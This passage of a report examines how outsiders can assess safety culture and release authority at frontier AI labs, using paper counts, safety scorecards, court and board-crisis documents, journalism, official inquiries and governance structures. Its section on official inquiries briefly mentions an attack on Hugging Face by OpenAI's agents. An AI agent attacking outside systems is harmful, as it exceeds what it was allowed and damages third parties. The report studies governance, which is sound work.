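The companies increasingly concentrated their safety research on alignment and pre-release testing, and became less interested in bias. Only 4 per cent of company papers, and 6 per cent of university papers, dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. These findings are good evidence of what companies choose to publish. Strauss and colleagues also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Citations show that other researchers find the work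 useful, but not whether the lab's own managers act on it.

A change in publication policy can change the number of papers a team publishes even if its work stays the same. Suppose a team completes 40 studies a year and publishes 30. If the company then starts checking every paper for commercial secrets and approves only 12, the count falls by 60 per cent, although the team still completes 40 studies. Something like this may already be happening. Strauss and colleagues warn that companies increasingly keep findings to themselves, and the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and could hold some back for six months.

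The count can rise for equally superficial reasons. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had started an alignment blog to share work in progress. Strauss and colleagues counted research blog posts from OpenAI and Anthropic as papers, and their original count had only 64 papers. An updated study might therefore show a surge in safety research at OpenAI after relatively few new posts, even if staff were only publishing notes that they used to circulate internally.

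Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards that labs publish with new models. That makes sense in a study of research, but system cards may be the main public work of a team like OpenAI's Preparedness team. A paper count therefore tends to leave out the staff whose work is closest to launch decisions.

### Two scorecards

Scorecards combine many indicators to cover more. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblowing, mostly from public documents and news reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

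Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. It kept individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

No company scored above a C+. The letter grades make small differences look larger. OpenAI's average of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the main table shows it dropping to a C since the previous edition, although another page of the report still gives it a C+. The institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use since that edition, so a company's grade could have changed even if its behaviour had not.

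*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower assessment, scoring the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work or have worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion it never mentions and 100 per cent on one it treats in an exemplary way.

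Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would score 54 per cent. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

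The table compares the two scorecards for the five companies in both that this report mainly discusses.

| Company | Future of Life Institute: overall | Future of Life Institute: governance | Stelling and colleagues: overall | Stelling and colleagues: governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | C | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 21% | 15% |
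| xAI | F | F | 16% | 16% |

The index and the framework evaluation both put Anthropic and OpenAI on top, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on safety frameworks. They disagree most about Google DeepMind, which comes third of the five for governance in the index and last in the framework evaluation. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only explicit commitments, and that Google DeepMind's framework relies heavily on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other scorecards also consider research output and reports on individual models. Each approach is defensible, but anyone who quotes a ranking should name the scorecard it comes from.

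### What a "speak-up culture" score measures

Anthropic and G42 both scored 90 per cent on "speak-up culture", one of the 65 criteria. In its policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the executive responsible for the policy, and protection from retaliation. It also ruled out non-disparagement clauses that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. G42 described clear channels for reporting in its framework.

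These are good commitments, but the researchers scored only the text. The score doesn't reflect how many people had used the channels, what happened to them afterwards, or whether their colleagues trusted the process. Two labs with the same paragraph in their policies would both get 90 per cent, even if one investigated every report and the other gave worse jobs to people who complained. A scorer who read only OpenAI's published policies before May 2024 would not have found the gag clause in its exit agreements.

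xAI provides an even odder example. Its framework scored 50 per cent for "tone from the top", helped by a statement that the company "seriously considers safety and security". Google DeepMind's scored 10 per cent. Yet the institute's later report found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, while Google DeepMind has a large and well-known one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem. They warn that they may overrate companies that promise a lot and do little, and underrate those that do more than they write down.

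The Future of Life Institute comes closer to measuring conduct by scoring a company's whistleblowing record separately from its policy. Reviewers found that the two did not match at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's policy was reasonable, for instance, but the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. The separate score is an improvement, but it depends on incidents becoming public. Some reviewers found no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Like silence from former staff, the absence of reports is weak evidence unless people there are free to speak.

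### Can anyone score a safety culture?

The institute concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, meaning the shared habits and expectations that affect how people deal with danger. Kroll and colleagues see a more fundamental problem. They argue that safety culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power and can't simply be installed, so the same procedure may work well in one company and do nothing in another.

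One example is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, rising rates helped cause the run that destroyed the bank. Someone scoring the bank with a checklist could have given it credit for a risk department, a risk model and a stress test.

Appointing an official critic can be just as hollow. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group knew the dissent was insincere. They argue that critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Documents can also become a formality, as the assessment templates did in Nahar and colleagues' study.

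Still, their argument doesn't show that culture can't be measured. In a study of 20 Israeli factories published in 1980, the psychologist Dov Zohar asked workers how seriously their managers took safety. Safety inspectors tended to give higher ratings to the factories where workers gave better answers. Similar surveys are now common in dangerous industries. A frontier lab could let an independent researcher run one, with confidential answers, although the results would be harder to validate because a lab has far fewer accidents than a factory.

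Researchers could also measure behaviour that a healthy culture should produce. Kroll and colleagues describe how Google and other technology companies keep online services reliable. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and when a service exceeds the limit, engineers can delay new features. Managers can override this, but the system discourages them from doing so and requires them to review what happened. A lab could count its safety overrides in the same way. Researchers would have to interpret the numbers carefully, because a rise in reported problems can mean that the systems are getting worse or that staff are more willing to report.

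### When labs know the indicators

The institute publishes its indicators, so companies know how to earn a better grade. Some changes would be real improvements, such as giving outside testers more time with a model. Others would take almost no effort. A lab could retitle its moderation staff, publish more blog posts or add a paragraph on speaking up. It could also earn credit for answering the institute's survey or endorsing a statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025, so those two indicators partly measure whether a company cooperates with the institute.

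When an item is easy to satisfy, a low score is more informative than a high one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of labs with a healthy culture have a speak-up clause, and 60 per cent of labs with a poor culture do. Finding the clause then gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favour of a healthy culture (90 divided by 60), while finding it missing gives a ratio of 4 in favour of a poor one (40 divided by 10). A careful lab may lack the clause because it writes short policies, but the omission still justifies some suspicion because a clause is so easy to add.

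Defenders of scorecards can reasonably argue that they are useful even when companies game them. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company makes a commitment, its rivals find it harder to claim that the commitment is impractical. Public scores can also put pressure on companies that care what recruits and regulators think, and fixed criteria make it easier to notice when a policy gets weaker. Outsiders can hold a lab to a promise even if the lab made it only to improve its score. In California, SB 53 makes such promises more credible by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

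The same fines could encourage labs to promise less. Even before SB 53 became law, xAI had removed specific capability thresholds that were in a draft of its framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, its Grok 4 model had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills. Outsiders who had kept the draft could see what had changed, which supports tracking these documents. But there is little evidence that scores improve conduct. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index between the last two editions, but no one knows whether the index contributed to that rise.

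The survey may be the most promising part of the index. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their safety evaluations only after the model was in broad use inside the company. That answer is specific and unflattering, and it covers the period outsiders know least about. In future surveys, the institute could ask how many safety objections staff raised before the last launch, how many of them delayed it, and how often an executive overruled the safety team. A lab could not improve those numbers just by rewriting a policy, though it could lie or refuse to answer.

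## What do courts, investigators and reporters with documents bring out?

Courts can order a lab to hand over messages that its staff sent one another years earlier, and reporters sometimes get such messages from people who kept copies. The lab can't tailor these messages to outside readers, as it can with survey answers or a published safety framework. They are among the best evidence of how a lab makes decisions, but they can also mislead.

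### What makes private documents different

An executive writing to a colleague usually wants to get something done that day. Her reader often knows the facts, so she can't stray far from them, and she can't adjust her account to fit what happened later. Her message is also dated. If a researcher warned her about a model on 3 May and she approved the launch on 5 May, those two messages are better evidence of whether she followed safety advice than most interviews.

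Private documents aren't always candid, though. People write memos to win arguments or to protect themselves, and outsiders usually see only the documents that somebody wanted them to see. In a lawsuit, each side searches the other's files and shows the court what helps its case. Suppose a well-run lab and a badly run lab each hand over 100,000 messages, of which 10 from the well-run lab and 50 from the badly run one sound terrible out of context. If the opposing lawyers quote the worst five in their complaint, the public sees five either way. The number quoted then has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it doesn't help readers tell which kind of lab they are looking at, although they can still learn something from what the messages say.

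Context can change what a message means. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk relied on private notes from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, the company's president, worried that it would be wrong to turn the non-profit into a company without Musk. In January 2026 OpenAI published longer passages from the notes and accused Musk of cherry-picking. Readers could then compare the two versions, but they could see only the pages that one side or the other had chosen to publish.

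Staff who expect a lawsuit also write less down. For years Google, which owns Google DeepMind, automatically deleted employees' internal chats after a day unless someone chose to save them. In 2024 Amit Mehta, the judge in the US government's case over Google's search business, remarked on how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. The people with the most to hide may therefore leave the fewest documents, so finding nothing incriminating is weak evidence of innocence.

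### What outsiders believed in November 2023

OpenAI's board crisis is a good test of these documents, because outsiders formed strong opinions within days and much evidence has come out since. On 17 November 2023 four of the company's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The four said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back. He returned within five days, and most of the old board left.

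The board's silence encouraged guesswork. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk wanted to know what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman. Reuters reported that researchers had warned the directors about a powerful discovery, which people linked to a project called Q*. Others assumed that the board had caught Altman in a serious secret offence, or that directors worried about safety had tried to stop a chief executive who wanted to grow faster.

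### What came out later

OpenAI's new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman. It also concluded that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal, and that his conduct did not require it. WilmerHale saw far more than any outsider has, but the public could not check its reasoning. Alex Heath of The Verge called the summary "frustratingly light on details", as quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024). The investigators never produced a written report, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised by the newsletter Tech Brew. Without one, later courts and historians have much less to request.

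In May 2024, Toner said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman could always supply an innocent-sounding explanation when directors raised a concern, as Fortune (2024) reported. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Toner knew the board's dealings firsthand because she had attended its meetings, but she had also lost her seat and had reason to defend the decision to remove Altman.

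Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, before the trial. Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo, which opened with the claim that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". He said that they had asked him for it and that he had thought they should dismiss Altman. He had not sent the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He had used a self-deleting email because he feared a leak.

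The memo is excellent evidence of what Sutskever believed, but his testimony weakens it as evidence of what Altman did. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor where Altman previously worked, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never checked it with that executive. Altman maintains that Y Combinator did not fire him.

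One section of the memo bears directly on the authority of safety staff. It concerns OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release, and GPT-4 Turbo, which the company released in November 2023. Sutskever accused Altman of misreporting to Murati what the executive Jason Kwon thought about the board's review of GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever said that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He also realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed it. Cross-examination can thus reveal weaknesses in a document that a reader would miss. Outsiders still need the launch records, which could show whether Altman tried to avoid the review.

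Sutskever had reasons to go easy on OpenAI. He still had a financial interest in the company, which had grown since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. That makes his confirmation that he had wanted Altman dismissed more believable. His lawyer would not let him say how much his stake was worth, so outsiders can't judge how strong the incentive was.

News reports of testimony leave out some of this detail. When Sutskever appeared at the trial in 2026, Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. In the deposition, he said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had not planned it, because it did not seem feasible until several directors had left. He also said the outside directors asked him to collect the screenshots. The two accounts may be compatible, but the news report makes his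 actions sound much more planned.

The table compares what many outsiders believed, or suspected, in November 2023 with the later evidence.

| Belief in November 2023 | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever had seen a frightening breakthrough | His memo and testimony concern Altman's conduct as a manager | Unsupported, probably wrong |
| The board had found one serious secret offence | The memos describe many smaller episodes | Overturned |
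| The directors no longer trusted Altman | Toner, Sutskever and OpenAI's own review agree | Confirmed |
| Murati had no part in the case against Altman | She supplied most or all of the screenshots | Overturned |
| The directors discussed a merger with Anthropic | Sutskever described a call with Anthropic's leaders that weekend | Confirmed by his testimony; he did not know who approached whom |
| Altman misled the board about safety | Toner says he did; OpenAI's review found that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal | Open |

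Toner's accusation and the review's conclusion about safety can both be true. Directors might trust a company's products and still dismiss a chief executive who gave them wrong information about how the company tested those products. To check Toner's accusation, an outsider would need the information the chief executive gave the board and the safety records from the same dates.

The documents also changed the picture of the board, which may have had good reason to distrust Altman and still have handled his dismissal badly. In 2023 many people saw the dismissal as either a principled stand or an amateurish coup. Sutskever testified that the process had been rushed and the board inexperienced. He had suggested several people for the directors to interview, but did not know whether they had done so. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

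### What the verdict settled

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. He sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and wanted the company to undo its for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the nine jurors took about two hours to decide that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes that their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, 18 May 2026, and dismissed his claims.

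The jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cutoff dates for his claims, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022. They never considered whether the founders had misused his donations or broken their promises to him, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. All of those dates are at least a year before the board crisis, so the verdict is not a judgment on Altman's conduct towards the board. Musk promised to appeal, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), but Tom's Hardware reported that the judge thought he would struggle because the jury had decided a question of fact rather than law.

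The evidence was more useful to outsiders than the verdict. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) concluded that both sides had been harmed. But Musk runs a rival lab, xAI, and his lawyers asked the questions that suited his case. That case was about money and broken promises, so they had little reason to ask how many safety tests OpenAI had cut short. The board crisis came up only because a magistrate judge had ruled that Altman's dismissal was relevant, and Sutskever's lawyer repeatedly objected that questions about it were a waste of time.

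Much of the evidence also stayed private. Sutskever's lawyers labelled his deposition highly confidential, and the published excerpts jump from page 132 to page 166 in the middle of a question. The lawyers agreed the other parties would return their copies of the memo within three days. Sutskever had written a similar memo about Brockman, which Musk's side did not have at the deposition, and the lawyers argued over whether anyone had requested it.

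### A profile with documents

Reporters can sometimes print what a court keeps sealed. In April 2026 the New Yorker published Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman, which draws on Sutskever's memos and on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The article runs to 16,000 words, according to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast on its legal implications.

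The two reporters explained their methods in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. They talked to more than 100 people over about a year, and to Altman more than a dozen times. Farrow said that most of their sources had found they could not rely on what Altman told them. This is stronger evidence than one resignation letter, because many people described their own dealings with him and the reporters could compare some accounts with documents from the time. But the sources aren't a representative sample of his colleagues, since the reporters chose whom to approach and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk.

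They also rejected stories they found no evidence for. Officials, investors and rivals had repeated damaging rumours about Altman's private life to Farrow, often as common knowledge. After months of checking, he found no evidence for them, and he traced part of the campaign to intermediaries of Musk, some of whom Musk had paid. An outsider who only counted how many people believed the rumours would have reached the wrong conclusion. Condé Nast, which owns the New Yorker, licenses its work to OpenAI, so the magazine had a commercial reason to be gentle with the company.

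The most useful detail about safety staff is the share of computing power that OpenAI gave its superalignment team. According to Tech Brew, Farrow and Marantz report that the team got about 1 or 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, instead of the promised 20. This makes it more likely that OpenAI broke the promise, as unnamed sources had told *Fortune* in 2024. Some of the same people may have talked to both *Fortune* and Farrow and Marantz, so the second report may not be fully independent. If the figure is wrong, OpenAI could show this by publishing its records of how it allocated chips.

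Amodei's notes contain an example of the difference between formal and real authority. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other developer that comes close to building advanced AI safely before OpenAI does. When Microsoft invested in 2019, Amodei's main safety demand was to protect this clause. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had acquired a veto over any such merger. Someone who read only the charter would have thought OpenAI could keep its promise without Microsoft's consent.

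Farrow also wrote that in OpenAI's early years, its leaders discussed a plan to have China, Russia and the United States bid against one another for the company's technology. Some staff threatened to quit, and the leaders dropped the plan. OpenAI says it was one of many ideas. If the leaders dropped it because of the threats, this is a rare documented case of staff stopping something they thought dangerous, but there may have been other reasons.

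OpenAI's replies to the New Yorker were revealing but hard to interpret. When the reporters asked to speak to people who worked on existential safety, a spokesperson answered, "That's not, like, a thing." The company did have staff working on alignment at the time, so the reply might show that managers had lost interest in the subject, or only that one press officer didn't know the term. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that Altman said safety researchers had left because his "vibes" didn't suit much of traditional AI safety. He defended his changes of position by saying that the field changes extremely quickly. Rapid change could justify a new safety technique, but it hardly explains why a team would get a tenth or less of the computing power the company had promised it.

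Days after the article appeared, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Altman called the article "incendiary" in a blog post about the attack, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He also apologised to people he had hurt and said he was not proud of his fear of conflict or of how he had behaved towards the old board, Kotova reported for Oninvest. This somewhat supports the directors' complaints, but it is too general to confirm any one episode.

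### How a book compares

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, including over 90 current or former OpenAI staff, and on a large collection of correspondence and documents. Hao, a journalist, first reported from inside OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI declined to cooperate with the book. Farrow and Marantz interviewed fewer people, but they could put specific allegations to Altman and print his answers.

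Fortune (2025) cites Hao's report that Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also left OpenAI to found Anthropic, had described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Farrow and Marantz quote Amodei writing in his own notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". The notes are better evidence of what Amodei thought before he had a competing company to promote, though they don't show that he was right.

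In 2025 the writer Andy Masley noticed that a comparison in Hao's book between a planned data centre's water use and a Chilean town's was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, and Hao corrected it. Masley could find the error because he had public figures to check it against. Readers can't check an anonymous account of an argument at OpenAI in the same way, however carefully Hao checked it herself. A book and a magazine profile may also share sources, so their agreement isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

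### What officials can compel

Officials can investigate without waiting for a source to come forward. On 30 September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and can ask a court to enforce its demands. But it must generally keep what it collects confidential unless it brings a case. It can also order companies to supply information for a published study, as it did for its 2025 report on AI partnerships.

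Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September, Axios reported. A senator acting alone can only ask for documents, like the House Democrats who wrote to Altman about the three dismissals. A Senate committee can issue subpoenas and publish what it gets, so its inquiries may be more useful to outsiders than the FTC's. Neither the FTC nor Hawley is known to have published internal documents from these inquiries. Senators like dramatic hearings, and a few alarming emails read aloud at one would be a selective sample, like the exhibits in a lawsuit.

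Parliamentary committees in Australia can also summon witnesses and documents, and they usually question witnesses in public and publish a transcript. But they can't easily force an executive in California to attend, and a company that committed contempt would be fined at most 25,000 Australian dollars. Persistent questioning can still produce answers that an outsider probably wouldn't get from a podcast. At a Senate hearing in September 2024, a Meta executive first rejected the suggestion that the company had trained AI on Australians' posts going back to 2007. Under further questioning, she agreed that it had used adults' public posts unless they had made them private.

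Legal power doesn't guarantee disclosure. California complains in its lawsuit that its subpoenas to OpenAI produced little. If a state attorney general has to sue to get more, a senator's letter is unlikely to succeed. Each inquiry is also about an incident or a suspected offence, so even a fully successful one might reveal little about how safety teams work in an ordinary month.

### The Challenger archive

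The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger space shuttle disaster and found that the ordinary months before a crisis can matter more than the crisis itself. On the evening before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. After a presidential commission published its findings, the usual explanation was that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules because they were under pressure to keep to the schedule.

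Vaughan began with the same suspicion. She had studied corporate misconduct, and when she saw that managers had repeatedly waived safety requirements for the seals, she thought she had found violations. But waivers were a routine part of NASA's procedures, which required engineers to analyse the risk and record why they accepted it.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed the rules. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals on earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged it to be within an acceptable margin, and the shuttle flew again, until damage that had once alarmed them seemed normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She argued that pressure to launch contributed by influencing what everyone regarded as reasonable, not by making a few managers ignore a danger they understood.

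Vaughan could overturn the first explanation because the archive was so large. The commission had interviewed more than 160 people and collected about 6,300 documents, totaling more than 122,000 pages. These records went to the National Archives, where outsiders could read them. Vaughan also requested records under the Freedom of Information Act and interviewed people who had taken part. She could see from reviews of earlier flights how engineers had reasoned before the disaster. Her book appeared ten years after the accident.

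There is much less evidence about OpenAI, and so far it mostly concerns Altman's character. Farrow and Marantz asked whether the public can trust him, and Musk's lawyers wanted to show that he had broken his word. They may be right about him, but capable, well-meaning people could also have accepted slightly weaker tests at each launch because the previous launch had gone well. An outsider would need the reviews of uneventful launches to tell these explanations apart, and hostile lawyers and angry former employees have little reason to release them.

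A private lab has no general duty to keep such records or release them to outsiders. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to it, and it can delete most old messages unless a law requires it to keep them or it expects a lawsuit. If OpenAI lists its shares, it will have to publish offering documents, but lawyers write those for investors. Safety staff may put less in writing after OpenAI's security team asked three researchers to unlock their phones.

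Governments have forced the release of large archives from private companies. In 2003, after the energy company Enron collapsed, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published hundreds of thousands of emails from Enron employees. In a 1998 settlement with American states, tobacco companies agreed to put internal documents from the lawsuits online, and researchers have used them to study what the companies knew about smoking. The Enron release exposed the emails of many people who had done nothing wrong, so a similar release from a lab would need careful redaction. California could seek a public archive of safety records as part of any settlement with OpenAI, and it should ask for files on uneventful launches as well as the Hugging Face attack.

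## Can outsiders tell who is able to stop a release?

Outsiders can often look up who has the right to stop a release, because labs state this in charters, share-offering documents and safety frameworks. It is much harder to learn whether that person could use the right against a chief executive who wants to launch.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained this gap in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a boss has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate can advise her. If the boss finds out what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, she follows his recommendation, provided their interests are close enough that she would rather have his favourite than no project. He then has real authority, although she still has the formal right to choose.

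Suppose a lab's chief executive has the right to approve launches. Let *E* be the chance that she studies a model's test results closely enough to form her own view, and *e* the chance that the safety team does. If she follows the team whenever she has no view of her own, the team decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If *e* is 0.9, the team decides 72 per cent of launches when she studies the results of one launch in five, and 18 per cent when she studies four in five. The lab's written policy could be identical in both cases. In this model, the team also investigates less if she usually decides for herself, because its work matters less often.

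The model assumes that an uninformed boss does nothing, because a badly chosen project could be ruinous. This may not fit frontier labs, because if a lab has already set a launch date, doing nothing means launching. The safety team then has to persuade the boss to stop, and it has real authority only if she trusts its judgement enough to accept the delay.

### What an unused veto means

Suppose a safety officer has had a veto for three years and never used it. She may have agreed with every launch. George W. Bush vetoed no bills in his first five years as president, largely because his own party controlled Congress for most of that time.

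Someone with the power to veto a release may never use it because product teams fix or drop anything they expect her to block, or because she knows the chief executive would replace her if she did. British monarchs, for example, still have the right to refuse assent to a bill, but none has done so since 1708.

If someone with a veto over releases has never used it, outsiders need other evidence of how strong it is. If product teams consult her before they set a release date, and often change their plans after she objects, they are probably deferring to her. If she has objected in writing and the launches went ahead unchanged, her veto is probably weak. If she has never disagreed with anyone, neither she nor anyone else can be sure how strong it is.

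### Formal authority at three labs

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has the highest formal authority at OpenAI. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, it has had the right to appoint and remove the directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to halt a release. The committee's chair at the time, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could attend the company's board meetings but was not a director. Most of the foundation's other directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, so in a dispute they might have to overrule their own decisions.

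The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework left launch decisions to the chief executive or someone he designated. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff made recommendations, and the board could reverse the decision. These roles may have changed since then. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company was revising its rules.

Anthropic's framework includes a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before the company rewrote the framework in February 2026, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) still lists such officers among the people who make these decisions. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Being a co-founder makes him hard to ignore,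 but it also gives him a large stake in the company's success.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. The 2025 versions of its safety framework relied on internal governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, and did not name an officer who could refuse a launch. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they had failed. Outsiders can tell who could replace Alphabet's management, but not who would decide to hold back a Gemini model.

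| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides under the safety framework | Chief executive or his delegate (2025 version) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (before February 2026) | Internal councils (2025 versions) |
| Board-level body | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | A safety and risk committee | Alphabet's board |
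| Who chooses the directors | The OpenAI Foundation | A trust chooses four of seven; the co-founders can decide the rest | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Founders' and investors' votes | Microsoft had about 27% of the shares in October 2025, but the foundation appoints the board | The co-founders have 50.1% of general votes; Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares | Larry Page and Sergey Brin have roughly half the votes |

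### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

A prospectus is the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Investors can sue over serious errors in a prospectus, so a false statement there is riskier than one on a podcast.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders control a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote them.

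Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. Such a disagreement could therefore let investors decide some board seats. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

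The trust's power over releases is indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can change the board but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust's four directors could vote to replace him by four to three, but only if they all agreed. If one of them sided with the founders, the trust would have to replace that director and try again, which could take far longer than a launch decision.

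The trustees would also need to know a decision was coming. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023, reported that they receive advance notice of certain important board actions. That right may not help if managers approve a model without a board vote.

Some outsiders have doubted the trust's independence for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written when its full terms were not public, noted that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. After Anthropic filed its prospectus, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees will get special shares that carry votes on a few matters, and these will be allocated almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have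 pledged to charity. If thezvi is right, the trust can check the founders and employees only as long as they choose not to overrule it.

thezvi also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They could hire safety experts, but in Aghion and Tirole's terms they start with a low chance of forming their own view of a model's test results. They would then depend on Anthropic's managers, or on the board's safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names its two members as the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

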